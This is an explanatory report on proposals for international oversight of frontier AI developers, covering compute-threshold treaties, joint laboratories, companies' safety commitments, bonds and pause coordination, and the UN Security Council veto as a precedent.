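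The countries that supply AI technology have begun to cooperate to keep supplies reliable. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They did not make chip sales conditional on AI safety rules. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, was expected to sign the following week. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, was not among the ten.

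### National institutes with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, whose strict rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The safety institutes would audit these models, their developers' information security and the way the companies are run. They could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable, a power that none of the designs above gives to an international body.

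Such thresholds are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Scholefield and colleagues found that the first threshold varied by a factor of 10,000 across earlier proposals for international rules.

| Proposal | First threshold, in operations |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
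| PauseAI | 10²⁵ |

Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so all four thresholds would have covered it. The lowest threshold would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous, so the agency would need far more auditors.

The treaty's effect would depend on whether officials must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review, assumes the burden will fall on officials, and wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would place it on the developer. If the tests are inconclusive, training continues under Righetti's assumption but stops under Miotti and Wasil's rule. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a strict reading of Miotti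 and Wasil's rule might stop every frontier model. A workable treaty would have to specify how much doubt is acceptable.

The institutes, which now test models with developers' permission, would also need new powers under their own countries' laws. A British finding about an American model would have legal force in California only if the United States had agreed to that.

### A halt led by the United States and China

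The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping the development of more capable AI until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The United States and China would therefore lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states.

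The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train successors in the usual way, because training GPT-4 already took about 20 times the upper limit.

To enforce this, members would have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach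 the upper one.

The rule would therefore stop a small group from secretly training a banned model, but not from doing an unapproved medium-sized training run. A hundred such groups, with about $50 million worth of chips between them, could reach the upper threshold in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites would make this take much longer, but inspectors still could not ignore small collections of chips entirely.

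The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build the same model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This would be much harder than counting chips, because inspecting a researcher's computer would not reveal work done on paper.

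A country that refused to comply would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If it were building superintelligence, members could then disrupt the project by other means. Of these proposals, this one has the toughest response to refusal and the most dangerous, because an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and they offer a staged version that governments could begin with.

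### A joint international laboratory

Several people have proposed that states develop the most capable AI together and forbid everyone else to do so. Tolga Bilge would require a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10²³ operations, and would ban development altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10²⁴ operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes dividing AI by risk instead. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and riskier ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop those that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would monitor members,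 and a separate body would settle disputes.

A joint laboratory would avoid much of the difficulty of a call-up. Its governing council would own the chips and the weights, and could stop a training run by instructing its own staff. But states would first have to persuade or force the companies to give up their most valuable work. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, with an international organisation controlling everything from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union suspected their motives and rejected it. The laboratory would also need an outside inspector, since it would hold the most dangerous systems and nobody else would have comparable experience.

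In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and their companies would start by sharing the cost of a pilot project, then gradually merge their other projects into it. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The plan may be easier to start, but China could reasonably see it as a rival programme.

*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) instead proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power to build competitive frontier models. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but predicts that these countries will need much more investment to keep up. The plan would give them more influence, but it would also add another competitor at the frontier.

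### Karnofsky's agency by consent

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 forum post *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* describes an agency that could take commitments from companies without waiting for a treaty. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, wrote that the agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international organisation. If it were a nonprofit, it would monitor developers only with their permission. It would try to have dangerous projects censured or shut down, and would help cautious developers share safety research that might be unwise to publish.

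Karnofsky deliberately avoids fixed triggers. His agency's influence would come mainly from its reputation for good advice, which governments would routinely follow. Governments could prepare for this. The US Congress, for example, could authorise the president in advance to act on the agency's formal recommendations. Cloud companies could also favour developers that the agency endorsed, so a developer that refused access to the monitors might have more trouble renting chips. In an extreme case, the agency could ask governments to suppress a dangerous project, by force if necessary.

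The arrangement Karnofsky describes is closer to a standing commitment than the treaties are, because a developer could sign an agreement with the agency right away. But it assumes that the agency and the leading company both mean well and trust each other. Without that trust, the agency would need a standing right of access.

### Who makes the promise

| Proposal | Who joins | What members supply | What the agency may order | What happens on refusal |
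|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman | States | National rules and warnings of emergencies | Little, beyond asking states to comply | Referral to the Security Council |
| Trager and colleagues | States | Laws and regulators that meet a standard | Reforms, as a condition of certification | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Belfield | States | Oversight of training runs and data centres | Reforms, while national regulators can halt training | No imports of advanced chips |
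| Scholefield and colleagues | States | Audits of large models and their developers | A pause in development | Enforcement by the state concerned |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, then others | Chips, inspections and limits on research | An end to large training runs | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | States | A shared laboratory and licensing rules | A ban on the riskiest work elsewhere | A procedure for disputes |
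| Karnofsky's nonprofit version | Companies | Access by permission | Nothing, but it can recommend | Criticism, and perhaps fewer chips |

Only Karnofsky's agency takes its commitments directly from developers. The Paris declaration of November 2026 is a partial exception among official texts, because heads of government and chief executives signed the same document. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities would supervise compliance, so the declaration gives no joint body anything to enforce. It also sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration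 lacked teeth.

International law allows companies to make binding promises to an international organisation. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed for minerals under the UN's Law of the Sea Convention must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The company reports to the Authority every year and accepts its inspectors, and a member state must sponsor the company and take responsibility for supervising it. An AI developer could similarly sign an agreement with an agency, and its government could commit to enforcing it.

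The seabed system also has a weakness that an AI agency would share. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority, applied to the US government instead for permission to mine. If a large AI power stayed outside an agency, a developer could similarly seek permission from that country.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

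Advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because their production depends on fewer companies. Each type of good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield. Many steps in AI chip production have between one and three. A few governments could therefore keep track of new chips if they wanted to. But far more organizations use such chips than buy plutonium, including hospitals, banks and universities, and inspectors would have to distinguish their work from a forbidden training run.

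The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has hardly needed to change. Inspectors can also count the operations used to train a model, but better training methods keep reducing the number needed to reach a given ability. If that number halved every year, a developer could build the equivalent of GPT-4 with fewer than 10²⁴ operations after a little over four years. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to adjust the compute threshold, and other researchers want a review every couple of months. Few treaties have changed that quickly, so states would have to let a technical committee set the threshold.

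The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for model weights, because they can be copied. When plutonium is stolen, an inspector can notice that some is missing, but copying weights leaves the original intact. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Once the weights have leaked, an agency can only try to control the chips that run them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An AI agency would therefore have to put more effort into preventing theft than the IAEA does, and would have less chance of recovering what was stolen.

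An AI agency would also face different politics from the IAEA. The five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only where they choose, and Chesterman notes that even the IAEA's own history calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. An AI agency's most important members would be the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It would need both countries to accept inspections at sites they had not chosen, which the IAEA never got the United States and the Soviet Union to do.

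The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons in separate treaties, with each side checking the other's compliance. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that states agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force in 1970 and concluded START, which cut the two countries' arsenals, in 1991. People who want "an IAEA for AI" often have the work of all three in mind. The IAEA came first and began with modest tasks, which is an argument for founding an AI body before its members agree on limits.

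### Official positions in 2026

AI developers called for an international body in June 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission took up the idea on 21 September in a joint statement, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders of Finland and Norway started the statement, and the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

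The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and sufficient access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when an AI system crossed an agreed capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and defines no threshold. Even if states founded the institution as described, crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting where they would still have to decide whether to act.

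The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the declaration, but not all of them rejected the idea. France organised a Security Council meeting on AI two days later, where its foreign minister called for world governance of AI. Britain prefers to develop safety standards in the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister supported closer technical cooperation at the Paris meeting in November but said that states could monitor models in different ways.

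Amodei also spoke at the Security Council meeting. He suggested that states start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, a way to report incidents that affect global security, and verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their promises. The proposals that ChannelNews quoted did not include an agency with the power to stop a developer.

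The United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. On 20 September, their senior officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel can carry warnings quickly, but it gives neither country a right to inspect the other's developers. It would still be useful to an agency, because no proposal in the table would restrain frontier AI development for long without both countries.

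### The case against a single agency

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a network of overlapping institutions. One reason for a network is that the main powers disagree about what technology rules are for. The United States has mostly left the internet to private companies, the European Union has regulated it to protect individual rights, and China has imposed state control and censorship. These differences have led to hard-fought elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications. An AI agency that had to satisfy all three might be able to set only very weak standards.

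The tasks also call for different members. Every country could benefit from a warning about a dangerous model, so a body that collects incident reports should be open to all of them. A few chip-producing countries could control exports, whereas a large assembly would slow them down. Inspectors who examine unreleased models need to keep developers' secrets, and developers would resist sharing those secrets with officials from a hundred governments. If one agency did all three jobs, a dispute over export controls could hold up an urgent warning.

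ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, has proposed a narrow core of binding rules. Amodei's suggestion to the Security Council follows the same reasoning, and Chesterman's general observation that stricter laws would have fewer adherents supports it. States could probably agree on a short list sooner than on a complete system of control, but its value would depend heavily on which rules it included. A ban on designing biological weapons with AI would be easy to support, but it would not have helped anyone investigate the breach of Hugging Face or the break-in in Australia. A requirement to report incidents promptly and admit investigators would have covered both.

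In a network of institutions, each one can assume that another is dealing with the problem, and the developer might choose to answer whichever one asks for least. If several bodies share the work, the standing commitment has to name the body that may make each request and say which instruction prevails when two conflict.

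## Keeping the promise when it becomes costly

A developer that has promised to follow a joint body's orders may later receive one that is far more burdensome to obey than it expected when it signed. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible if the other parties can see beforehand that the promisor will still be better off keeping it when the time comes.

Suppose a developer that joins a body expects a one-in-ten chance of having to halt training at a cost of $400 million, which makes its expected cost $40 million. If membership brings it $60 million in business from cautious customers, it gains by signing. But if the body later orders a halt, the cost is the full $400 million, and the developer has already earned much of the $60 million. Unless a breach would cost it more than $400 million, it now gains by refusing. The managers who signed may have been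 sincere, but their successors or shareholders may not accept a loss that once looked unlikely.

A developer with a standing commitment could still refuse when called on, but it would be breaking a promise, unlike the governments that stayed out of Rwanda. No joint body has yet called on a frontier developer, so the best evidence of whether one would comply comes from the promises that developers have made to governments and the public.

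### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these promises. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreeing in 76 per cent of cases and settling the rest with their co-authors.

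The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They had promised to limit access to employees who needed it, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect threats from insiders. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds. The average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, which is too high to fit these scores.)

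A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the sixteen companies also develop few models of their own. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the weights were unprotected, but it shows that outsiders could not check a promise that much of AI safety depends on.

Companies scored better on promises that demanded little of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the companies had no models that generate either and mostly received their marks automatically.

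None of the eight promises required a company to stop anything, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how it would respond to a halt. According to the text OpenAI published, the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but nobody was responsible for deciding when that had happened.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove they have been completed. Specifying this evidence would also have helped with OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute, which outsiders could not measure.

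### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to stop in extreme cases. They also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to meet some part of the promise. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The six included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but also Mistral AI in France and Inflection AI in the United States.

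METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development. All twenty companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but only eight had written down when they would halt development.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

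The wording of the frameworks matters more here than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and do not make clear who decides. Several measure their risks against their competitors'. If each company is allowed to take a risk because another already does, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

Even under a precise framework, a company still judges its own compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that several companies have delayed or restricted a model after internal tests, so self-judgement has had some effect. Outside compliance reviews would help, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

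### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise of this kind and later withdrew it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this with a promise to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, reprints both passages.

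Under the new wording, Anthropic may continue without adequate safeguards if it believes a competitor is close behind. Competitors may usually be that close. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Only Anthropic decides whether a lead of a few months is significant.

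Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable in the current environment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, but it applies to every developer, and if all of them accept it, none will stop training.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. *Silent Revision* also found that Anthropic had removed a commitment to delete model weights without specifying this in its announcement, which said only that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments.

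Anthropic did not break its pledge, because its policy allowed it to change the text. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, and some changes may have improved the policy. But a company that can rewrite a promise on its own still has the option of refusing. Under a standing commitment, it could weaken the promise only if the oversight body agreed.

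### The measures of November 2026

According to the Spanish-language trade publication Diario TI, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures of November 2026, including the six-week delay to its next model, as experiments and not permanent commitments. A passage that Häggström quotes confirms that Amodei described the 14-day wait this way. Amodei called the measures as a whole "first steps" which "we hope to formalize over time".

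The delay is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to an order, because the company chose the timing itself and no incident had forced it to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a competitor releases a stronger model would be a much better test.

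Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access in September. Making the promise permanent evidently did not settle what the company must supply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

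The 14-day wait can still be useful as an experiment. If Anthropic recorded how much research it held up, a joint body could use the figures to set a longer wait that every developer had to observe.

### Legal forms

A developer can make the same promise in several legal forms. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How fast | How the developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
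| Public pledge | Nobody directly, though regulators and shareholders may sue over misleading claims | Years for a lawsuit | By rewriting the pledge |
| Contract | The oversight body, through a court or arbitrator | Days for an emergency order, years for damages | By giving notice, or by paying damages |
| Charter provision | Shareholders, or the body if it holds a special share | Weeks to months | By a vote to amend the charter |
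| Licence condition | The licensing authority | Hours to days | By giving up the licensed work or moving it abroad |
| Statute | A public agency or prosecutor | Days to years | By moving abroad or getting the law changed |
| Treaty | Other states, and national authorities that apply it | Months to years | By moving to a country outside the treaty, or if its government withdraws |

California has given public pledges some legal force. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so the state may be enforcing a weak promise. The fine is also tiny compared with what a developer could gain by finishing a forbidden training run.

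A contract is the quickest way to give a joint body rights of its own, since it needs only the two parties' signatures. Its weakness is that courts often award money instead of ordering a company to do what it promised. American courts also will not enforce a payment set in the contract if it punishes a breach instead of reasonably estimating the loss. The oversight body's own loss might be small, because the public would suffer most of the harm from an unsafe model. The contract should therefore explain how the parties calculated the payment and name an arbitrator who can issue an order within days.

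OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a public statement, not a corporate charter, which is the legal document that sets up a company and that its directors must follow. Shareholders can usually amend a corporate charter by a vote, and outsiders have no right to enforce it. An oversight body could hold a special share in each developer, with the single right to block changes to the safety provisions in its corporate charter. The US government took a similar "golden share" in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

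A licence gives an authority the most direct power, because the authority can suspend it first and argue the case afterwards. But a legislature has to create the licensing system, and a treaty also needs several governments to agree. Developers could sign contracts now that remain in force until a law imposes duties at least as strict. An independent arbitrator, not the developers, should decide when a law has met that standard.

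### How large a bond must be

A bond makes breaking a contract more expensive. The developer deposits money with a neutral holder and forfeits the money if it breaks its promise. Let *g* be the developer's gain from a breach, *b* the size of the bond, *V* the value to the developer of remaining a member, and *q* the chance that the body detects and penalises the breach.

A developer that breaks its promise gains g, but with probability q it loses both the bond and its membership. Its expected profit from the breach is

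g − q × (b + V)

It has no financial reason to break the promise if this is zero or less. The bond therefore works when

q × (b + V) ≥ g

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by finishing a training run it had promised to halt, has an even chance of escaping a penalty, and places no value on membership. For the bond, b, to deter it, 0.5 × b must be at least $2 billion, so the bond must be at least $4 billion. The table shows how this minimum changes with the value of membership and the chance of a penalty.

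| Value of membership | Bond if q = 0.25 | Bond if q = 0.5 | Bond if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8bn | $4bn | $2.5bn |
| $1bn | $7bn | $3bn | $1.5bn |
| $2bn | $6bn | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| $4bn | $4bn | $0 | $0 |

Every $1 billion of membership value reduces the necessary bond by the same amount. This helps explain why FINRA can collect fines from brokers without a deposit of this size. An AI body could make membership more valuable by persuading large customers or insurers to require it. Better inspection also reduces the necessary bond. If it raises the chance of a penalty from 0.5 to 0.8, a developer that places no value on membership can deposit $1.5 billion less.

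However, the body should not rely too heavily on V, because a developer that expects a breach to put it far ahead of everyone else may think it will no longer need the other members.

The bond must also keep its value in a crisis. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and some states let large companies promise to pay instead of making a deposit. Wyoming accepted such a guarantee for $411 million from Alpha Natural Resources. When the company went bankrupt in 2015, the state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million. An AI developer should deposit cash or government bonds, not its own shares, which might collapse after a serious incident. If the developer forfeits the deposit, the money should go to victims or a common fund, so that the oversight body does not profit from finding a breach.

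A bond that is too small may do harm. In an experiment published by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, six day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra time, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Company boards are used to asking what a breach of contract would cost, and might decide that a $100 million bond was a fair price for continuing.

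No bond will work if the expected gain is large enough. Imagine a developer worth $1 trillion that sees a one-in-five chance that a forbidden training run would give it a lead worth $10 trillion, for an expected gain of $2 trillion. If the chance of a penalty were even, deterring the developer would require a bond of $4 trillion, four times the company's value. Even if detection were certain, the bond would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the company could lose. Some executives think the first company to build superintelligence would gain more than that.

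The oversight body would also have to guess how much the developer would gain by breaking its commitment, which depends on what the developer believes about its own unpublished research. A bond works against ordinary temptations, such as withholding logs or launching a product a month early, but it cannot be the main safeguard against a company that thinks it is about to win the AI race. To stop that company, the body would need some way to prevent the training run.

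### Promises that depend on other developers

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, AI might be safer if every developer slowed down, but each fears defeat if it slows down alone. That fear could arise in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each developer would slow down if it were sure the others would too.

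Take two developers, A and B, that must choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A. B faces the same choice.

| A's choice | B's choice | Result for A in a prisoner's dilemma | Result for A in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 4 | 4 |
| Continue | Pause | 5 | 3 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | Continue | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, developer A does better by continuing, whether developer B pauses or continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would get 4 if both paused. A promise from B to pause does not help, because A would take advantage of it by continuing.

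In the assurance game, A wants to pause if B does. If B pauses with probability p, A can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from continuing, so pausing is better when p is more than one half. Here the developers mainly need reliable information about each other, and inspections might be enough.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described something close to an assurance game, since they wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to say this, because it would gain if its competitors paused. Asking for a bond is more informative. A developer that intends to pause when the others do expects to get its money back, while one that intends to continue would risk losing it.

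A bond can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If A expects to lose more than 1 point of its bond by continuing while B pauses, its payoff from doing so falls from 5 to below the 4 it gets when both pause, so it prefers to pause too. The penalty doesn't have to apply when B continues, so each could promise to pause if the other does, and lose its bond if it breaks that promise.

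*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme of this type, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version, the only pressure to pause comes from the public. In stronger versions, developers agree to pause together, accept the findings of one shared auditor, or have a legal duty to stop.

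The scheme would deal with developers' fear of falling behind, but it would also give them a new reason to hide bad results, because one failed test could halt work across the industry. The oversight body would therefore have to run the tests itself or watch them closely. It should also decide whether the condition for pausing has been met. Anthropic's revised pledge depends on what the company believes about its own lead, which no competitor can verify.

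Conditional promises are more fragile if they require everyone to take part. Suppose five developers have signed, and each is 90 per cent likely to be ready to pause, independently of the others. If one of them will pause only when all four others are ready, its condition is met 66 per cent of the time. If three of the four are enough, the figure rises to 95 per cent. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so it is still not in force thirty years later. A body for AI should therefore accept a pause by most developers, provided they include those close enough to the frontier to take the lead.

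### Leaving the agreement and practising for a call-up

If a developer could leave overnight, it could escape any order it disliked, so agreements usually require notice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country must give three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it would have expired. In January 2003, it argued that it had only one day of notice left and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. A developer that suspends its notice should have to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

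The notice period for leaving should be longer than a frontier training run. Otherwise, a developer could give notice when it started a run and have left by the time the body wanted to inspect the finished model. Twelve months might be enough. If the body has already opened an investigation or ordered a halt, the developer's duties should continue until that case is closed, and its bond should stay in place for some time afterwards. Notice also protects the other members, who learn that a competitor may soon be free to race and can decide whether to renegotiate or prepare to leave as well. But a very long notice period would discourage companies from joining.

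Rehearsals can reveal, before an emergency, that a developer can't or won't keep its promise. Four times a year, with little warning, the body could order each developer to halt a training run for an hour, hand over a set of logs and admit two investigators. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for an hour would cost $200,000. The exercise might show that the engineer on duty has no authority to stop the run, or that nobody can restart it cleanly from a saved copy.

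A real halt costing $400 million would be 2,000 times as expensive as the exercise, so a successful exercise shows that a developer is able to stop, but not that it would be willing to in a real case. A refusal is more informative, because a company that will not stop for an hour is unlikely to stop for a month, and the body would learn this while it still had time to warn the other members. The developer should also lose a small part of its bond each time it refuses, so that everyone can see the holder pay the money out.

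## Bodies that depend on those they must restrain

If a joint oversight body orders a developer to halt a training run, the developer's engineers have to stop it, on machines the company owns or rents. The engineers work under the laws of a country whose government may want the run to continue. A bond makes refusal more expensive, but the body still cannot stop the run itself. The United Nations Security Council has had similar difficulty restraining its most powerful members since 1946.

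### The veto in the Security Council

A Council decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting no. The Council therefore cannot impose sanctions on one of the five or use force against it. Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. By the end of October 2026, the United States had cast 95 vetoes, 51 of them to protect Israel, and Russia had cast 18 to protect Syria.

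Other UN members objected to the veto early. In December 1946 the General Assembly "earnestly" asked the Security Council's five permanent members to make sure their veto did not impede the Council, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Assembly could not compel them, and the Soviet Union cast 93 per cent of all vetoes up to 1969.

The Council was able to act in Korea in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was absent. He had boycotted its meetings since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and two days later the Council recommended that members help repel the attack. In July it asked them to put their troops under an American commander. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and could then block any further step. The Council had no forces of its own, so its action also depended on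 the United States, which already had troops in Japan and wanted to use them.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Uniting for peace* in November 1950, by 52 votes to 5, to try to get around the veto in the Security Council. When a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the crisis and recommend collective measures, including armed force against an aggressor, but it cannot order any state to take part.

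The Assembly used the procedure on two invasions in the same week of 1956. Britain and France had attacked Egypt and vetoed the Council's response. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and their troops left within two months. The Soviet Union had also vetoed the Council's response to its invasion of Hungary, and it kept its army there when the Assembly told it to withdraw. The outcomes differed largely because the United States refused to help Britain defend the pound until it agreed to leave Egypt, while nobody had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union that they were willing to use.

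There is a good case for the veto. The United States never joined the League of Nations. Japan left after the League criticised its seizure of Manchuria, and Italy left after the League imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia. At the founding conference of the UN in 1945, the great powers made clear that they would not join without a veto. An American delegate, Senator Tom Connally, tore up a copy of the Charter to show smaller countries what rejecting the veto would do. None of the five permanent members has left the UN. The veto also prevents the Security Council from voting to go to war with a nuclear power.

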